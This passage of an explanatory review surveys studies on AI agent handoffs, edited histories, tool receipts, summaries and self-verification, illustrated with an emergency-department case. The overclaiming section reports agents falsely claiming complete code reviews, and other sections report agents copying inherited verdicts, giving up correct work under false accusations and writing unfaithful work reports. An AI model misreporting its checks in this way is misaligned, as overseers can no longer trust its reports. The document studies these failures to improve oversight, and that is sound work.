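| Version of the history | Entry for Thursday's dinner | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "Stored curry" | 50.1% |
| Rewritten | "Stored soup" | 43.7% |
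| Unchanged, with a neutral note | "Stored curry", then a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Unchanged, with a truthful note | "Stored curry", then a note that curry is wrong, soup is right and the plan still has curry | 65.8% |

Both models did worse with the rewritten history, even though it contained the right answer and a model that just copied values from its context should have done better with it. They may have treated the history as a list of finished work and not gone back to a slot that looked done. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost came from the slot with the error. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the rest, which came from other slots.

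A follow-up on the same 319 saved points also casts doubt on the idea that the mismatch alone causes the harm. In it, the researchers sometimes corrected the plan as well as the history. Rewriting the history lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score by 5.1 points when the plan was still wrong and had no clear effect when the plan was right. It lowered GPT-5.5's score by 6.0 points when the plan was wrong and by 5.5 when it was right. Something about the rewrite itself seems to have hurt GPT-5.5, even when the rewritten history matched the plan.

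The truthful note added 15.2 points over the neutral note, and 11.6 of those came from the slot it corrected, so the models mostly used the answer they were given. In another test, the full note added 16.5 points and a note with only the right value added 11.7, while a note that only identified the wrong value made no detectable difference on average. A developer therefore needs to know the right answer to get most of this benefit, and that answer is often unknown.

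The note was truthful and the rewrite was not, but they also differed in other ways. The note came at the end, in a user's message, left the wrong value visible and made clear that work remained. The rewrite changed the agent's own earlier action. Some models correct an error more readily when it appears in a user's message, which alone might have given the note an advantage. Testing a false note and a truthful edit to the earlier action would separate the effect of truthfulness from the effects of these other differences, but the experiment included neither.

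### When a receipt is true and when it is false

The paper's second experiment, on 65 tasks from AppWorld's simulated phone and office apps, varies the facts as well as the history. The researchers stopped an agent just after it first changed an app's data, for example by saving an email draft. They either kept the app's receipt confirming the change or replaced it with a message that the operation had failed and changed nothing. Separately, they either left the change in the database or undid it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to finish the task, in 1,040 runs altogether.

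| | Success receipt | Failure receipt | Effect of the success receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28.5% | 45.4% | −16.9 points |
| Change present in the database | 48.8% | 38.5% | +10.4 points |

The researchers might have concluded that success receipts do harm if they had tested only the top row, or that these receipts help if they had tested only the bottom row. Across both rows, agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks after a success receipt and 41.9% after a failure receipt, which makes it look as if receipts hardly matter.

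The important result is the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, 10.4 − (−16.9) = 27.3 points. If one receipt were more encouraging, it would help equally in both rows, so the subtraction would remove that advantage, along with any general benefit of having the change already in the database. The remaining difference depends on whether the receipt and the database agree. Agents completed 47.1% of tasks when the receipt was true and 33.5% when it was false.

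Part of the 27 points may come from details that the subtraction can't remove. For example, some success receipts include the ID of a new draft, which is useful only if the draft exists.

After a success receipt, agents sent the same request again in 53% of runs when the change was missing and in only 10% when it was there, so they often discovered that the change was missing. False failure receipts made duplicate records more common. In tasks where the original change had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second one in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%. The treatment agent might likewise order amoxicillin twice if its history wrongly showed that the first order had failed.

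Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. The interaction was positive and statistically significant in six of the eight models at the paper's stricter threshold, and in seven at the usual one. The exception at the usual threshold was GPT-4o-mini, which resent the request in more than half of its runs under every condition.

### How often do histories and facts disagree?

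The researchers chose the saved points and created the false receipts themselves, so their success rates don't show how often agents face such conflicts. The paper gives one count of naturally occurring cases, from the 1,350 runs that supplied the saved points for the grid experiment. Agents declared 1,074 of those runs finished, and 393 of the finished runs (37%) contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed.

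Those receipts were accurate, because the agent had stored the value. A receipt shows that an action happened, but a later reader can mistake it for evidence that the action was right. Receipts that misreport the action may be much rarer. In the runs that supplied the AppWorld tasks, all 72 writes with a success receipt had changed the database.

### Small models that repeat a failed call

Keeping an error in the context can also do harm. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) showed six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) a failed tool call and its error message, then compared the probabilities of four possible next calls, including the one that had just failed. On average, the probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the failed attempt to 54% after it.

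To test whether the models had simply misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral message saying the system had recorded the call. About 83% of the effect remained, measured in log-probability, so most of the harm came from the call's text in the context, where a model can copy it. The effect was generally weaker in larger models from the same family, and the study doesn't show whether it occurs in today's leading models.

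Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks with different treatments of its failed calls.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
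| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Keep both, but block the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. The model always chose the most likely next token, so the same context resulted in the same call. A model that samples its tokens might make a different call, but its context still wouldn't show what had already failed.

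A short description removes the text that the model tends to copy while leaving a record of the failure. The model repeated itself less with the description, but in a test this small the difference could be due to chance. The paper suggests at one point that the description raised task success, but its results show a drop from 42% to 33%, which could also be due to chance. Avoiding repeats was not enough to solve more tasks because many of the model's other actions were ordinary prose where the task required a tool call.

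### How often do agents recover unaided?

A developer may not need to edit the history if the agent is about to notice its mistake. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using computers and websites. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem one step later and soon reopened the airline's site.

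Agents recovered from 725 of the errors without outside help, at a rate of 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one recovery took 78 steps. Immediate intervention would therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem itself.

After recovering from an error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier recovery. If so, deleting the mistake and its repair would remove a useful example. But an agent that can recover from typing in the wrong field once can probably do it again, whether or not the first recovery is still in its history. Researchers could test this by deleting the earlier recovery from some histories and comparing how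 often agents recover from later errors.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. One remaining error can be enough to ruin a task, but the gap overstates how much recovery helps, because harder tasks probably cause both lasting errors and failure.

The researchers also built a predictor of which errors would last. On desktop tasks, it caught 59% to 75% of the lasting errors, depending on the agent's model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They didn't test whether acting on these warnings improved the agents' results.

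### What a summary or handoff note should preserve

When a summary replaces an agent's history, its writer has to choose what to keep. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these choices in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through, had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. Across 12 summarising models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5. Part of the drop may be because the agent was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

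To see what the summaries lost, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol list what an agent would need to know at each stopping point, and people reviewed a sample of its work. The lists averaged 28 items. The examples below apply the four categories to the emergency department.

| Kind of information | Share of items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 38.4% | BNP is 900 pg/mL |
| Progress | 24.4% | The agent has ordered amoxicillin |
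| Constraints and goals | 20.7% | A physician must approve any change of drug |
| Status of claims | 16.5% | Pneumonia is suspected, not confirmed |

Summaries preserved 69% of the items, left out 25% and distorted about 6%. A common error was turning an open hypothesis into a settled conclusion, much as "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" in human notes. This error appeared in 56.7% of the failures where the agent stopped early and 46.0% of those where it ran out of actions. The percentages are consistent with there being only 67 early failures, so the difference could be chance. When a summary left out an important fact, failed agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work they had already finished.

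The contents of a summary should depend on what the agent can look up again. On coding tasks, where the agent's edits stay in the files, its success rate after compression rose from 64% when the researchers stopped it a quarter of the way through to 86% at three-quarters. On search tasks, where the evidence existed only in the context, success fell from 53% to 35%. A summary can therefore be brief about a file the next agent can open, but it should preserve evidence that would take many searches to find again and the options the agent has already ruled out.

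Even when the files survive, they don't show why someone changed them. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and gave its unfinished work to another agent. They tested three models as successors, giving them the same files but different records of what had happened. The table shows results for a successor that used the same model as the first agent.

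| What the successor received | Tasks solved | Median number of actions and tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and the full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |

For all three successors, having some record of the earlier work reduced this measure of effort by 20–59%. The improvement in tasks solved ranged from 1 to 15 points and was not always statistically significant. Successors that had only the files took the most steps when the first agent had seen a test fail and changed the code in response. They could see the new code but not the failed test that prompted it.

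The structured notes had fields for what had changed, the evidence, what was uncertain, what to verify and what might need undoing. They did about as well as free-form summaries, so a fixed layout doesn't seem to help much by itself. The prompts told successors to treat any record as evidence to verify rather than as fact. Even so, notes slightly lowered one model's success on unfinished tasks. KC and Budathoki warn that a successor may trust the previous agent's interpretation too much.

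Some entries are better deleted. Min and Chen found that most to-dos in summaries had no source, and tested a filter that removes unsupported entries before the agent reads them. It raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1–8.9% across four combinations of model and benchmark. The filter has to run on every new summary, because summarisers keep producing such entries. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary contained about four of them. If nobody has acted on a plan, deleting it doesn't leave unexplained changes in a file or database, as deleting the record of an action can.

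This creates a difficulty for handoff notes, which should list unfinished work even though to-dos are among the entries most likely to be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to keep the user's request in its original words and link each remaining task to that request or to something the agent has observed. For the woman in the emergency department, such a note could contain:

- **Claim:** Pneumonia, entered by Dr. Lee at 14:10.
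- **Status:** Unconfirmed. The treatment agent now considers heart failure more likely.
- **Evidence:** BNP is 900 pg/mL, which suggests heart failure but does not rule out pneumonia. The chart does not record what Dr. Lee found on examination.
- **Done:** The agent ordered amoxicillin at 14:30. The order was still active at 15:20, according to the pharmacy system.
- **Still to do:** Ask Dr. Lee about the examination, then confirm or cancel the order.

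The entry about the order comes from the pharmacy system because the 14:30 receipt shows only that the agent placed the order. The time of the check matters too, since Dr. Lee could cancel the order at 15:25 and the next agent would still read in the entry that it was active.

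## How can one tell whether an agent re-derived a conclusion, and does it help?

A treatment agent that receives a handoff note like this one may reply, "I reviewed the evidence and agree with pneumonia." It could write that after working through the blood results or after copying the diagnosis. A single answer can't show which, because an agent that re-derives a correct diagnosis would also agree with it. To find out, a tester has to change the diagnosis in the note and see whether the agent's answer changes too.

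### The same case with different verdicts

A sound test gives the agent the same cases several times. The evidence stays fixed, and only the inherited conclusion varies.

| Version | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Hidden | The chart, with no diagnosis |
| Shown | The chart and "pneumonia" |
| Reversed | The chart and "heart failure" |
| Shown with reasons | The chart, "pneumonia" and an argument for it |

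Comparing the hidden and shown versions measures the effect of the verdict. This comparison counts overrides when the verdict is wrong and mistakes the verdict corrected when it is right. Comparing the shown and reversed versions measures how far the answer follows the verdict when the evidence stays the same. Adding or removing the reasons separates the effect of the verdict from the effect of the argument for it.

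An agent that always diagnoses heart failure would give the same answer in every version and pass the reversal test without reasoning well, so the tester also needs to know its accuracy in the hidden version. A changed answer can be reasonable if the physician examined the patient and the agent can't, because the agent should then give the physician's diagnosis some weight. The reversal test is easiest to interpret when the chart contains enough evidence to settle the case.

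Hiding a verdict takes some care. A chart without the word "pneumonia" still gives the diagnosis away if it says "day 2 of antibiotics".

A model's answers also vary from run to run, which can look like an effect of the verdict. An agent that is right 60% of the time on a question has a 65% chance of passing the two-out-of-three standard that Gong and colleagues used, but it will still be wrong on 40% of later runs, regardless of the message. The tester therefore also needs a comparison like theirs, in which the agent reconsiders the question without the verdict.

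### Why total accuracy misleads

Suppose the inherited diagnosis is right in 80 of 100 cases. Working alone, the agent is right in 58 of those 80 and in 12 of the other 20. The table compares working alone with two ways of using the diagnosis (all figures are invented).

| | Correct when the verdict is right (80 cases) | Correct when the verdict is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent working alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
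| Agent that copies every verdict | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Agent that weighs the verdict | 70 | 10 | 80 |

When the agent copies the physician's diagnosis instead of making its own, its accuracy rises from 70 to 80. It gains 22 correct answers from the physician but loses all 12 that it would have got right when the physician was wrong. A developer who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the agent had become better at diagnosis.

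The last two agents have the same total but would score very differently with a less reliable physician. If the verdict were right only half the time and the rates within each column stayed the same, the copying agent would get 50 cases right, the agent working alone about 66, and the agent that weighs the verdict about 69. A developer needs separate scores for right and wrong verdicts to make this calculation.

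### What an agent says about its own checking

An agent's statement that it checked something is weak evidence that it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service before its release. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

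Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, they claimed to have completed the review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the gap. Agents therefore falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and touched every file in 366. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, only 47% of such claims would be true. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so the rate in everyday work may be lower.

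The record of what an agent opened is much better evidence. The researchers planted defects in the files, and agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, but only 1.8% of the time when they had not. A treatment agent that never opened the blood results almost certainly did not re-derive the diagnosis from them. But opening a file doesn't prove that the agent studied it. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

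Seeing a conclusion can also make an agent less likely to check the evidence behind it. In Nakayashiki's tests of inherited beliefs, agents chose to inspect the record behind the crucial constraint in 20.1% of responses when their memory stated the constraint, and in 66.9% when Nakayashiki removed it from their memory. The constraint was out of date, and agents that chose their own two look-ups made the right decision in 34 of 150 cases. When Nakayashiki forced agents to open the crucial record, they made the right decision in 145 of 150. To force that look-up in practice, a developer would first have to work out which record is crucial.

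An agent's written reasoning is harder to interpret. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of how models check answers, distinguishes checkers that work out the answer themselves from checkers that only look for inconsistencies in the reasoning they were given. The distinction is useful, but some of Gong's receivers worked through the right evidence and still gave their teammate's wrong answer. Reversing the earlier verdict and seeing whether the agent's answer stays the same is therefore a stricter test than judging whether its reasoning looks independent.

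An agent may abandon a correct conclusion even after really checking it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 models by falsely telling them that correct work was wrong. Agents did not protect work they had just built and verified any better than work they had inherited. With the work they had just built, they used the evidence to resist the accusation about seven percentage points less often, although the average damage was about one point lower.

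### How much is a passed check worth?

A tester can also measure whether an agent's checks find errors known to be there. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, did this with ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, restored the computer to that state, and ran the official test. They could then compare the agent's own check with the true result.

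Agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs, but the checks detected only 61.4% of wrong solutions. Solutions were wrong 92.7% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 51.5% of the time when it reported none.

The last figure is low partly because most first solutions were wrong. Correct solutions passed the check 90.3% of the time and wrong ones about 38%, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.3. The averages imply that about 30% of first solutions were correct. A pass raised the probability that a solution was correct to about 52%, so it is much weaker evidence than the word "verified" suggests.

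Agents repaired about half of the errors they detected. Their accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, so continuing to work on a solution helped. These agents could run their programs and see the results, unlike an agent that only rereads its answer.

### Rereading in the same context

Early reports that models could correct themselves often relied on access to the correct answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some methods used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%.

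Without the answer key, GPT-4 did worse on maths questions each time it reviewed its answers, scoring 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4 had answered most of the maths questions correctly at first, so it had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

For the same number of responses, separate attempts improved accuracy more than debate did. In another maths test, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 83.0% when three copies debated and produced nine responses between them, and 88.2% when Huang and colleagues took the most common of nine separate answers. In a writing task, self-correction appeared to help only because the first prompt was poor. With a better prompt, the model scored 81.8% in one call, and self-correction with seven calls lowered that to 75.1%.

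These results come from 2023 models, and the GPT-4 scores are based on 200 questions. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. Current reasoning models have had far more such training, so the 2023 figures are a poor estimate of how often current models replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

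### Hiding the draft during the check

Other researchers tried to stop models from copying their mistakes by keeping the draft out of view. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, did this in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
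3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
4. It writes a final answer using the draft and the answers to the questions.

This is the "factored" form of the method, because step 3 uses separate prompts. In the "joint" form, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt, with the draft in view. A third form adds a step that compares each answer with the draft. The table gives results for biographies written by Llama 65B, an older open model.

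| Version | Facts that were correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Check with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Check with the draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Draft hidden, then compared with the answers | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and comparing the two answers afterwards added another 7.7. The model apparently had to both produce the second answer independently and look for conflicts between the two.

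The check also removed some correct facts. Multiplying the columns suggests that the best version cut wrong facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and correct ones from about 9.3 to 8.8. The loss was proportionally larger on lists of people born in a given city, where the best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list but also reduced correct names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

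With the draft hidden, open questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" worked slightly better than yes/no questions such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", which contain the claim the model is supposed to check. Precision (the share of listed items that were correct) was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions, in a test of only 55 lists.

### A fresh session or a different model

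Today's models can review much longer work, and starting a new session is an easy way to keep them from seeing how they produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and compared several kinds of review by the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviewer models from other companies. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error, and a perfect score is 100.

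| Reviewer | Errors found | Findings that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |
| Claude, fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Claude, fresh session with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the work | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4, only the work | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1 |

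A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session. Its small advantage over a single review in the same session could be due to chance. An earlier version of the study reported a significant advantage, but Song later excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

The experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh session. Song had Claude plant the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning that defended them. A model reviewing its own mistake would also see the reasoning that led to it. However, the fresh reviewer did not see the original request, so the comparison changes two things at once. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calls the advantage of a fresh-context checker "plausible and not established", and proposes giving the same work and instructions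 to a checker with fresh context and one without.

The method takes one extra session. Song puts the typical input at 5,000 tokens or less, compared with more than 50,000 for a long working conversation, so a fresh review may take less compute than asking for one at the end of that conversation.

Replacing one of two fresh Claude reviews with a fresh GPT-5.4 review increased the number of errors found from 64 of 150 (42.7%) to 85 (56.7%). But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. On the 145 errors for which the data allowed a comparison, one review by each model found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a stronger one.

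The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 errors on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64 on its own. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. Song notes that the result comes from one of the better combinations of runs. Other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors, and other pairs of Claude reviews found as few as 30.0%.

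A different model can also reject correct work because of gaps in its knowledge. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from such gaps, and most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. Song did not report the cost per review for all the models, so two reviews by different models may cost more than two by the same one.

### Checks against a tool or a measurement

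A checker is most useful when it has access to more than the agent's answer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared programs that use a model to judge whether an agent has completed a task. One that was given only the agent's final response scored no higher than 0.70 F1 (out of 1) with any of eight models. The best program, Sauron, could look up the agent's actions and the resulting state. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it had 97% recall and 94% precision.

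Sauron gathered better evidence and still cost about 20% less than the next best program, because it looked up only what it needed for each requirement. With GPT-5.6 Sol, another program, which compared snapshots of the whole environment, cost 6.9 times as much as Sauron and scored 0.04 lower.

Some checks don't need a second model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes automatic checks that run while a model reasons and alert it when a step breaks a rule. Of the wrong answers in which these checks found a violation, 21% to 51% ended up correct. The checks can also reject valid steps, such as replacing the square root of x² with x, which is wrong in general but right in a problem where x is positive.

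Checking a conclusion with a tool can fail to catch an error if the tool's output is incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an archive search returned "Found 20 document(s)" but left out a disclosure that a clearer version of the output included. An assistant used the result to answer how many documents the archive had for 1920, and a verifier that read the same output accepted the answer. In most cases like this, verifiers reversed their judgment when they saw the clearer version.

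Developers could make such checks easier by asking agents to report their evidence as well as their conclusions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reports state what each check established and list unfinished checks separately. In one case it describes, an agent cut the output of a code-checking tool down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms", which shows that the tool ran but not what it found. Nobody has tested whether such reports help readers make better decisions.

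### Blinded second readings in medicine

Doctors have faced the same problem with second opinions. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomised trial that resembles the comparison of hidden and shown verdicts. According to Healio (2022), 149 pathologists examined skin biopsies from 90 patients without seeing any earlier diagnosis, then examined the same images more than a year later with another expert's diagnosis. Across 5,322 readings, they were significantly more likely to move towards the diagnosis they were shown.

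Some pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that earlier diagnoses had a similar effect on pathologists who had said they were "not at all" influenced by them. People's statements about their own independence therefore also seem unreliable.

In routine breast screening in England, two readers examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed 1.1 million screenings in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. In about a third of them, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

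| | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader also recalls when the first does (first screening) | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls when the first does not (first screening) | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women finally recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The second readers seemed to follow the first readers' decisions to recall a woman, but not their decisions not to. Disagreements normally go to arbitration by a third reader or a group, so a second reader who agrees only because the first recalled the woman removes that check.

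The difference in recalls may have other causes. The first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though they made their decisions before the second reader did. The screening centres therefore probably differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in recalls at six centres that used both methods, but the difference in cancers detected could be due to chance.

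Blinding has also had a drawback where there is no arbitration. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which blinded pairs found 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%, but blinding led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. There were 2.6 instead of 1.4 per 1,000 screenings for one type of biopsy and 5.9 instead of 4.7 for another.

A second reading can add false alarms even when it is independent. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer, so there were about six or seven false alarms for each additional cancer found.

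### Delaying the verdict instead of withholding it

Blinding removes useful information along with the bias. Most of the pathologists in the skin biopsy trial preferred to see earlier diagnoses, and the trial report recommends blinding only if the goal is an independent opinion, but a patient usually wants the most accurate one. A treatment agent that never sees the diagnosis "pneumonia" loses whatever the physician learned from the examination, just as Gong's receivers became less accurate when the researchers removed correct messages.

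Blinding should hide the earlier verdict but not the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three models judging answers had F1 scores of 0.19 to 0.22 without the source document and 0.34 to 0.48 with it.

Forensic scientists use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which delays information instead of withholding it. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. Other information about the case follows in stages if the examiner needs it. The examiner can still change a judgment, but the first version stays on record, so a reader can see what changed and after which piece of information.

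The treatment agent could likewise read the chart without the diagnosis and record "heart failure, 70%" before seeing the physician's note. Letting the same agent make the final decision may undo the benefit, because Gong's receivers gave up correct answers even when they had answered first, and Zeng and Zhang's evidence-first prompt did not reduce errors. The recorded answer is more useful if a disagreement leads to a further check, such as a question to the physician or another blood test.

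In the example with 100 cases, suppose there are only two possible diagnoses. The agent's first answer and the inherited verdict then disagree in 34 cases, and the verdict is right in 22 of them and the agent in 12. To do better than copying every verdict, an arbiter has to settle more than 22 of the 34 correctly, or about 65%. An arbiter that was right three-quarters of the time would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 80 to between 83 and 84. Even a perfect arbiter would reach only 92, because in the other 8 cases the agent and the physician make the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to trigger a check.

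Arbitration is practical in breast screening because blinded readers disagreed about only 3.6% of women. The agent in the example would need arbitration for a third of its patients.
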